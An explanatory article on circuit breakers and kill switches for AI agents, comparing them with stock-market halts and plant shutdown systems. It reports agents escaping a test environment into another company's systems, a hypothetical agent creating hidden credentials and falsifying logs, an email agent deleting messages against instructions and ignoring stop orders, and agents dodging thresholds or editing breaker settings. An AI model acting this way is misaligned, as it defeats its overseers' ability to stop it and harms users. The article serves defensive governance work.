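# AI agent governance and circuit breakers for halting dangerous AI systems

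## What AI agents are and what a circuit breaker does

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, with little human direction. Agent governance consists of the rules, technical controls and institutions that people use to decide what agents may do and who is responsible for them. A circuit breaker is a technical control that slows, pauses or stops a system when a preset condition occurs, with a rule for restarting it. The name comes from the device that cuts the current in an overloaded electrical circuit, and stock exchanges also use the term for automatic trading halts.

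Interest in circuit breakers for AI rose sharply in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress the same month. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the legal scholar Oren Perez, found that only seven of forty existing AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the forty fully sets out how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again.

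### From chatbot to agent

According to Perez, an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot because it has direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services, so it can take actions that a chatbot would only describe.

Suppose an online shop's payment page starts failing at three in the morning. A chatbot can list the likely causes, but an engineer has to get up, log in and try them. An agent receives the alert directly. A program wrapped around a language model, called a harness, sends the model the alert and a list of tools for reading logs, restarting programs and changing settings. The model replies with a text command that names a tool and how to use it, such as to read the last hour of the payment program's log. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model, which produces another command, perhaps to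 restart the program. If the page still fails, the model tries something else, and this repeats until the errors stop or something outside the loop stops it.

The harness can do all this only because it holds credentials, which are the keys, tokens or passwords that give it access to the log and the payment program. The agent also relies on several sets of computers, often with different owners. The model may run on chips in its developer's data centre (running a trained model to get outputs is called inference), the harness on a machine in the shop's office, and the payment program on servers the shop rents from a cloud provider. So several parties can halt the agent. The developer can stop answering the shop's requests, the shop can close the harness, the cloud provider can cancel the credentials, and a data-centre operator can switch off the machines.

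Each of these halts leaves something in place. Closing the harness ends the agent's work but doesn't undo any settings it has already changed. Cancelling a credential locks the agent out of the payment program, but another credential that nobody knew of would still work. If the agent has started other agents to help it, they may keep running after it stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, therefore includes a shutdown signal that passes down to every sub-agent, and a time limit after which an orphaned sub-agent switches off. None of these steps deletes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it again.

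### What governing an agent requires

To halt an agent, someone must first know that it is running and for whom, which can be hard. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), notes that agents in tests have already acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. It also describes a hypothetical agent that a mid-sized firm runs on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations and creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so that no complete list of its access exists. Meanwhile, it gives the firm falsified logs. A record of what an agent did is therefore much more useful if the agent cannot write to it.

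Governance also means limiting what an agent may do in the first place. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that look after servers. The agent may read anything on the live system, needs a person's approval to change something there, and may not delete anything. The person who approves a change sees who asked for it, the reason, the exact command and a preview of its effect. The approval covers only that command and then expires. Budgets cap how many commands the agent may run and how much money it may spend.

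Human approval can fail, however, because agents produce so much activity that their overseers tire and fall into automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists both among the causes of oversight failure, even where an organisation has full control over its agents. This is a large part of the case for automatic halts.

Another question is who has the power to stop the agent, and who is accountable if nobody does. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, no one stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, someone mostly had the practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear legal or institutional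 authority to use them. For physical harms and incidents involving agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The 80% may overstate how rarely people intervene, because the incidents come from a database of harms, which probably contains few cases where someone stopped a system early enough to prevent harm.

### The five parts of a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker has a signal, a threshold, a decision-maker, a stopping action and a restart rule. The repair agent at the online shop can illustrate all five.

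A circuit breaker's trigger has two parts, a signal and a threshold. The signal is what the breaker measures. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the breaker counts refused commands and failed repairs of the same component, and checks whether a change improved the fault that set off the alert. The threshold is the value at which the breaker acts, such as three failed restarts in a row.

The decision-maker halts the agent when a threshold is crossed. It can be software, which acts immediately, or a person, who may be unavailable but can recognise that the third restart failed for a harmless reason. Even when software makes the decision, someone has to set the threshold at three failed restarts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns that choice to the organisation's governance body, so that the threshold is a policy the body is responsible for rather than a number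 chosen by a programmer.

The stopping action is what the breaker does to the agent. At the shop, the breaker might block every command that changes something but still let the agent read logs, or it might close the harness. A good stopping action also saves the state of the work, because whoever investigates will need it.

The restart rule sets out who may turn the agent back on and what must be checked first. In the server design, the breaker hands the incident to a person. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests that a system should first restart in a "safe mode", used only for diagnosis, until someone has confirmed that the danger is gone. It also suggests that the system should disconnect by default if the breaker fails or an attacker tampers with it. That is sensible for a shop's repair agent, but it would be more disruptive for an agent that helps to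 run a hospital, since every fault in the breaker would interrupt the hospital's work.

### Kill switches, throttling and pauses in training

A kill switch stops a system completely, usually on a person's order. It needs no threshold and has no built-in restart rule. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term more broadly for any emergency system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. Companies use it more loosely still. The software firm MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Nvidia's Sentry, which Lacsina describes in *Nvidia builds hardware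 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, quarantines an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary. Sentry is closer to a circuit breaker, because no person could give an order that fast.

The difference matters most at the restart. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, such as agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, because breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem and makes a quick reset safe. He recommends escalating measures against a system that tries to escape human control. Officials would authorise each measure separately and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because an automatic reset would give the system another chance to escape.

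Throttling slows a system or limits access to it without stopping it, for example by capping the number of commands per minute. It can be the mildest setting of a circuit breaker, and it gives someone time to check what the system is doing.

A pause in training affects a model that a company is still developing. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives the ability to replicate without human help as an example of a capability that could require halting development. Like a circuit breaker, such a pause has a signal and a threshold, but it does not affect agents already in use. Perez similarly points out that the calls from AI companies in 2026 to slow development leave open who may stop a running system, and on what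 evidence.

### False and missed triggers

A false trigger is a halt without real danger, and a missed trigger is a real danger that does not set off the halt. Both happen with much simpler machines, such as escalators. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station and his clothing caught in the steps. As Perez recounts, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them; he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can also injure people, because the steps stop abruptly.

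An agent's circuit breaker can fail to trigger because its monitoring doesn't detect the danger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. A circuit breaker that relied on that monitoring alone would have let at least half of the attacks through, however well it could stop an agent.

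Making a monitor more sensitive raises the number of false triggers. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, and a company's agents take a million actions a day, it will raise about a hundred false alarms daily. The company can tolerate that if each alarm pauses one agent for a minute, but not if each one shuts down the payment system. The acceptable rate of false triggers depends on how much the halt stops, so Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down critical infrastructure over a wide area.

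In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even when one is trivial to build, because a shutdown would lose them business.

### Where a halt can act

A halt can act at any level from an agent's software to the electricity supply. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control at a level the "intervention owner", who may not be the company that built or owns the AI. Colgan and colleagues arrange halts as a ladder that ends with the least precise and most costly.

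| Where the halt acts | Who can carry it out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and network access | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| The model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| The data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling or out of reach |
| Wider internet connections | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | One missed path keeps the agent online, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
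| The electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

At each level a halt can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A broad halt is more likely to catch an agent whose location is unknown, but it also cuts off everyone else who depends on the same machines. The right choice depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest stopping a criminal who misuses a commercial model by blocking the person's internet address or access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader halts at once, and those who control them have to coordinate. Whoever orders a halt must first find out where the incident comes from, which halt would end it with the least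 disruption, who controls that halt and how to reach them. Afterwards someone has to check that the halt worked.

Sometimes a halt is broad because nobody has built a narrower one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after someone demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Perez. Full access returned on July 1, after the company trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

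Stopping a system is easier when it runs on known machines. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer told Hall, though he thought doing this on a global scale was almost impossible. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those where its model could have been trained.

### The phrase "AGI circuit breaker"

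AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The term "AGI circuit breaker" has no settled definition, but several mechanisms come close to the idea. Probably the closest is in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which describes circuit breakers as automatic measures that slow or halt large numbers of agents interacting in a controlled market. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes much the same idea for a single agent, under the name "safety interlock". One of its interlocks stops the agent when U_p > U_max, where U_p measures the agent's power to achieve goals, whether through intelligence or resources, and U_max is a fixed limit. This is meant to halt an agent whose power is growing too fast for people to reach the emergency button in time. U_p is well defined in the mathematical model, but nobody has an agreed way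 to calculate it for an agent built on a language model.

Other uses of the term "circuit breaker" differ more widely. In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, a personal blog post that treats AI and AGI together, Rosenfeld (2026) proposes literal circuit breakers, mechanical and unconnected to the internet, that would cut the electricity to the internet and so to AI. Townsend reported in *Capsule Security Launches 'AI Circuit Breaker' to Stop Rogue Agents* that the security company Capsule launched a product in September 2026 that uses specialised models to detect and stop an agent's harmful behaviour before it does damage. CORDIS describes in *Pioneering safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence* a European research project on AGI that plans fail-safes to correct a system's harmful reasoning as it happens, so that the system can keep running safely. Pignati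 (2026) explains in *Using Circuit Breakers to Secure the Next Generation of AI Agents* a 2024 technique, also called "circuit breakers", that interrupts harmful outputs inside a model as they form rather than halting an agent.

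## Automatic halts in stock markets and industrial plants

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988, and refineries and chemical plants rely on automatic emergency shutdowns. Both kinds of system have a much longer record of false and missed triggers than any circuit breaker for AI agents.

### Halting the whole market

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. US exchanges responded with market-wide circuit breakers, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's markets regulator, approved the following year. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400, to give traders time to find out what was happening.

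The exchanges have had trouble setting the thresholds ever since. A 250-point fall in the Dow was 12% in 1988 but only 4.5% by July 1996, because share prices had risen, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points, which was still too low. On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After the restart it fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the rest of the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared with advisers from large financial firms, says SEC staff later concluded that the thresholds needed to be much higher. The Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff saw little sign that buyers were running out.

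In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. The "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010 didn't reach it. The Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes, with some shares selling for a penny, and then rebounded within minutes. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the first threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. At about 2:45 p.m., a much smaller automatic breaker at the futures exchange CME paused trading for five seconds in contracts on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Prices began to recover at around the same time, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

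The current rules date from 2012. They measure the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. A central data processor receives a new value of the index every second. When the index falls past a threshold, the processor sends a message to the exchanges, which stop trading in every stock without waiting for a person to decide. After 15 minutes, the exchange that lists a stock reopens it with an auction, which matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price.

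The S&P 500 first crossed the 7% threshold in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and did so on four days. It crossed within six minutes of the 9:30 a.m. opening on March 9 and 12, one second after the opening on March 16, and at 12:56 p.m. on March 18. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly each time, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The weak point was the connection between the stock exchanges and CME, which did not receive the automatic messages. CME staff waited for word on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute late. Some 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

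The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market, because prices swung less afterwards, but the SEC considered the evidence inconclusive. Prices usually swing most at the start of the day, so they would probably have settled somewhat anyway, and three of the halts came too early to compare trading before and after. The SEC found that the halts caused no apparent harm. The index fell further after all four halts, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close.

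### Limits on single stocks

In May 2012 the SEC also approved limits for individual stocks, called "Limit Up-Limit Down". Each stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If trading cannot return to the band within 15 seconds, the stock pauses for five minutes. Unlike the market-wide breaker, these limits respond to rises as well as falls. According to CertFuel, an exam-preparation site, the width of the band is 5%, 10%, 20% or 15 cents, depending on the stock's category and price.

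These pauses are much more common than market-wide halts. In March 2020 they affected over 28% of the stocks on the two main US exchanges, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

The worst day for the single-stock limits was August 24, 2015, when they triggered 1,278 trading pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in just 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of stocks and trade like a stock themselves. Normally traders keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning they often couldn't tell what the holdings were worth, because many of the stocks had not started trading. By 9:35 a.m. the New York Stock Exchange had opened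 trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) reports a study of 462 funds that the consulting firm Cornerstone Research did for the regulator. Trading paused in 90 of the funds, more than four times in 50 of them and 11 times in one. Three funds tracked the S&P 500, so they held practically the same shares, but trading paused in only one. Between that fund's two pauses, the gap between the prices that buyers offered and sellers asked grew to more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times in the other two funds.

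The pauses may have worsened trading in that fund or resulted from trading that was already bad. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. A five-minute pause ends whether or not those traders have come back, which would explain why some funds stopped again so soon. In a survey, fund providers, traders and exchange officials agreed that the rules should change but not on how, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

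Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker did not trigger. The largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for New York stocks that had not yet opened, as SEC staff explained in a note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. With up-to-date prices, the index would have crossed the 7% threshold for a 15-minute halt. But the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40 a.m., so a halt would have kept the market shut during a recovery that happened without one.

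### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 4, 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index reached the 5% threshold shortly after 1 p.m., according to the CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). It reached the 7% threshold seven minutes after trading resumed, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016).

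On January 7, trading first halted at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016). The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) reports 14 minutes of trading for the whole day, so the market closed about two minutes after trading restarted. BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reported that the Chinese regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had amplified the market's swings.

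The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders sell faster as a threshold gets nearer. A trader who expects the market to close at a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 5% or 6%, even if she thinks the shares are worth more, because she may otherwise be unable to sell until the next day. Other traders reason the same way, and their sales push the index to the threshold. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) describes this reasoning but also attributes the fall to the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, which some analysts expected to bring more than a trillion yuan of shares onto the market. The end of the ban could explain why prices fell on January 4, but it doesn't so easily explain why they fell fastest just after a halt.

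China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so the market was already close to the second when trading resumed after the first halt. In New York in October 1997, the two halts were also less than three percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day. The working group noted a view that the narrow gap had added to the selling. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited China's experience when it recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% back to 10%.

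The evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect. The S&P 500 fell 6.07% on March 11, short of the 7% threshold, and 12.18% on March 16, short of the 13% threshold. The working group concluded that neither threshold had acted as a magnet. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, examined detailed trading records and found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. Both groups had an interest in showing that the breakers worked, and they had only four halts to study, one of which came a second after the opening. Cornerstone's tests of the single-stock limits are compatible with either view. The SEC reports that trading became harder around those limits, but about as much as in other large price moves. That could mean the limits made no difference, or that traders withdrew in anticipation of them.

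The magnet effect may depend on how long traders expect to be locked in, so the Chinese and American evidence may not conflict. After a 7% fall, a US trader who has failed to sell has to wait 15 minutes, but a Chinese trader had to wait until the next day. In the US, only a 20% fall stops trading until the next day, and the working group drew no conclusion about that threshold because it had no data.

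### Why firms need their own stop controls

A circuit breaker triggered by price changes is poor protection against one firm's faulty software, which can ruin the firm without moving the whole market much. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unintended trading on August 1, 2012.

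Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function had a counter to stop it from sending orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server started the old function and kept sending orders. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

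Knight had several chances to stop this. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but staff didn't generally read such messages. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped the trading when the account passed it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Senior staff saw the account growing as soon as the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. They tried to repair it while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which started the old function on those as well.

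Knight had two parts of a circuit breaker, a signal and a threshold, but had connected neither to a stopping action. Even a basic check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight had reviewed its own and decided that they complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under that rule (SEC, 2013).

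### Emergency shutdowns in plants

An industrial plant can also be badly damaged before anyone works out what has gone wrong. Refineries and chemical plants therefore have what Feldgoise and colleagues call safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. For example, if sensors detect that the pressure in a furnace's fuel line is too high, a controller closes a valve and the furnace goes out.

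Engineers count a shutdown system's missed triggers as well as its false ones, which they call spurious trips. Spurious trips interrupt production, and stopping and restarting a large process can itself be dangerous. Frequent spurious trips also give operators a reason to bypass the system.

Engineers can reduce both kinds of failure by installing several sensors and making them vote. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks when there is no danger. If the sensors fail independently, the results are as follows.

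| The plant shuts down on an alarm from | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of two sensors | 0.1² = 1% | 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 0.01² = 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% | 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03% |

With two sensors, the plant can reduce missed dangers only by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. With three, it can have fewer of both than with a single sensor. A two-of-three system misses a danger only if at least two sensors miss it. If each sensor independently has a 10% chance of missing a danger, the chance that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%.

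These figures are much too optimistic if the sensors share a fault. Suppose the sensors all take their readings through the same pipe, and a blockage in it accounts for half of each sensor's misses. Then none of the sensors works in 5% of dangers. Each still misses 10% overall, but the two-of-three system now misses about 5.8% of dangers instead of 2.8%, and the one-of-two system about 5.3% instead of 1%. Adding more sensors to the same pipe can never bring either figure below 5%. Putting a different kind of sensor somewhere else would help more.

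The stock market had a shared fault in August 2015, when old prices distorted the only index that the market-wide breaker used. In 2021 the working group recommended that a second, independent organisation also calculate the S&P 500, which would help if the first organisation's computers failed. But both calculations would be wrong if both organisations used the previous day's closing prices for unopened stocks.

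### When a halt is worth its cost

How sure should an operator be of the danger before halting? Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a false halt and *L* the loss from a danger that nobody stops. Assume that a halt averts the whole loss and costs nothing when the danger is real. Halting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and carrying on has an expected cost of *pL*. Halting is cheaper when

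(1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a false shutdown costs a plant $1 million and an explosion costs $99 million, the plant should shut down whenever the probability of an explosion is above 1%. Most shutdowns at probabilities just above 1% will be false, so a record of false shutdowns doesn't by itself show that the threshold is too low.

This probability also depends on how common the danger is. Suppose the danger is present in one check out of 1,000. In a million checks, a single sensor from the example above will detect 900 of the 1,000 dangers and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only 8.3% of its alarms are real. The two-of-three system will detect 972 dangers and raise about 298 false alarms, so about 77% of its alarms are real. If the loss is nine times the cost of a false halt, the operator should halt when the probability is above 10%, which means halting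 on an alarm from the two-of-three system but not on one from the single sensor.

If a halt averts only a fraction *a* of the loss, the threshold rises to *C* / (*C* + *aL*). In the plant with the $99 million explosion, a shutdown that prevents half of the damage is worthwhile only if the probability of an explosion is above about 2%. The rule also gives a reason for US exchanges to stop trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall but to close for the day only after a 20% fall. A longer halt costs more if the alarm is false, so it requires stronger evidence of danger.

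### What carries over to AI

Market breakers apply most directly to markets where AI agents trade with one another, because these also have prices to measure. The lessons of Knight's failure apply to any company that runs agents. A company can check an agent's actions just before they take effect, connect its limits to a mechanism that stops the agent, and tell staff when to disconnect the agent even if they haven't yet diagnosed the problem. It can also test its breakers regularly, as exchanges do. Under rules the SEC approved in 2022, US exchanges must take part in every industry-wide test and report on each market-wide halt within six months.

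The signal that triggers a halt is harder to transfer to AI agents. Prices are public, exchanges measure them continuously, and everyone agrees on what a 7% fall is. No such number exists for how dangerous an agent's behaviour is, so a monitor has to judge the danger from records of what the agent did. Several monitors may share a fault, particularly if they use the same underlying model. Repeating a check may not help either, as with the simulated attacks that Anthropic's monitoring never caught.

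The losses are uncertain too. If one expert thinks an escaped agent would do 99 times as much damage as a false halt, and another thinks 9,999 times, the first should halt the agent when the probability of an escape reaches 1%, and the second when it reaches 0.01%.

Plant engineers usually know which state is safe, such as a furnace with its fuel cut off. The safe state for an agent depends on what it is doing. If a breaker stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system, doctors may find some records in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither.

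Finally, an AI agent, unlike a price or a valve, could try to avoid being halted. If it knew the breaker's threshold, it could keep its activity just below it, and if it had access to the breaker's settings, it could change them. Traders can also respond to a breaker, and in China they rushed to sell before it closed the market, but they could not switch it off.

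## Limits and stop controls on agents in everyday use

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, after she had told it not to act without her approval. She had asked OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model handle a person's email, calendar and files, to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", and the agent lost her instruction to wait for approval.

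A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task fills that space, the harness replaces the older text with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait, and nothing else prevented the agent from deleting messages, because it still held a credential that allowed it to.

Yue used her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:01 p.m. she wrote "Do not do that", a minute later "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash every message older than February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. She ran to the computer running the agent and killed its processes.

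Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had become overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox was never big enough to trigger compaction, so those weeks gave no evidence of what would happen when compaction occurred.

### Why typing "stop" may not work

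When a user types a message to an agent, the harness can either recognise it as a command and end the run itself, or pass it to the model as more text to process.

According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, OpenClaw normally holds a message that arrives during a run until the agent's current commands have finished, then passes it to the model before the model chooses its next step. If the current command is a loop that deletes a thousand emails, the message waits for the whole loop. Even then, whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds to the message.

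The harness ends the run only if the whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list. OpenClaw's *FAQ* lists twenty such phrases in English, which now include all three of Yue's orders. OpenClaw (2026) added at least two of her orders, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", in release 2026.2.24, apparently numbered for the day after her post. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so the model would receive it as ordinary text.

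An agent can start a separate program in the background, and that program may keep running even after the agent recognises a stop phrase. According to the FAQ, users should then ask the agent to kill the program.

After the incident, the agent apologised and saved a rule in its memory requiring it to get explicit approval before acting. That rule is still text that the model has to interpret. Yue had edited such text before the incident, deleting every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. A stop control has to work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions, so it has to sit outside the model.

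### An identity for each agent

Stopping one agent without stopping others requires a way to tell them apart. If five agents at a company share one key to the payment system, the company can't cancel the key for only one of them, and the payment records won't show which agent did what.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance", which is roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. Two instances of the same model can behave differently if, for example, an attacker has hijacked one of them. Existing identifiers cannot tell them apart, because a user account covers everything that a user's agents do, and the key to an online service usually identifies only a user or a device.

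The proposed ID consists of a unique string of characters and linked information about the instance, such as who runs it, its past incidents and any other instances it has started. The record of other instances can help investigators halt a group of agents. If one agent has started 200 others to send out fake reviews, an investigator who catches one of them could trace the original and then the other 199.

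An ID can also be forged, or copied from an honest agent to a malicious one. A digital signature from the company that issued the ID exposes forgeries, but a copied signature is still valid, so the ID must also be tied to the particular agent's messages. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs. A bank might, for instance, slow down requests from agents without an ID but still accept them.

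An outside organisation that wants an agent stopped also needs to know whom to contact. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A bank that notices strange payments by a shop's agent could report the agent's global identifier to the shop, which could then look up the local one and halt that agent.

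Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it, as a licence plate does for a car. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only for legal action. They also point out that IDs are useful only if other organisations recognise them, whereas tools for intervening in or undoing an agent's actions help even if only one company adopts them. A company with a small budget would therefore do better to start with its own permissions and stop controls.

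### Permissions, approvals and limits

Yue's agent needed to read her emails and write suggestions. If its credential had allowed only those two actions, the mail server would have refused every deletion, no matter what the model had forgotten. Narrow permissions work even when nobody has noticed a problem.

Some agents need to take actions that are hard to undo. For these agents, the harness can hold each command until a person approves it, as in the design for server-repair agents described earlier. The approval has to be a step in the software, whereas Yue had asked for it only in the conversation.

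Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of an agent, so a company has to choose which actions need it. A good first test is whether the action can be reversed. Moving an email to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days is less serious than erasing it, though moving thousands at once may still need approval.

With a rate limit of 20 deletions an hour, the agent could have deleted at most 20 messages while Yue was typing. Before someone stops it, an agent can take at most as many actions as its rate limit multiplied by that person's reaction time, so a company that needs an hour to respond at night could set a lower limit then.

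Spending limits work similarly. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a control that blocks an agent's requests to a model once the agent has used up its budget. This suits an agent stuck in an expensive loop, but it would have done little for Yue because deleting email costs almost nothing.

In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop after a set number of steps, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval, and a breaker that detects loops. He recommends using them together because each catches failures the others miss.

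### Logs and cancelled credentials

A log lets people work out what an agent did and what they need to repair. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends recording each agent's actions, messages to other agents and intermediate results under an ID unique to that agent. It also recommends deciding in advance who is accountable for what, since several agents and people may contribute to a failure without any one of them being decisive.

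Cancelling an agent's credentials often doesn't cut off its access immediately. Many services use tokens, which are temporary passes that an identity system issues and that other programs accept until the tokens expire. Okta, which sells such a system, says its "kill switch" for agents is a manual procedure. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too.

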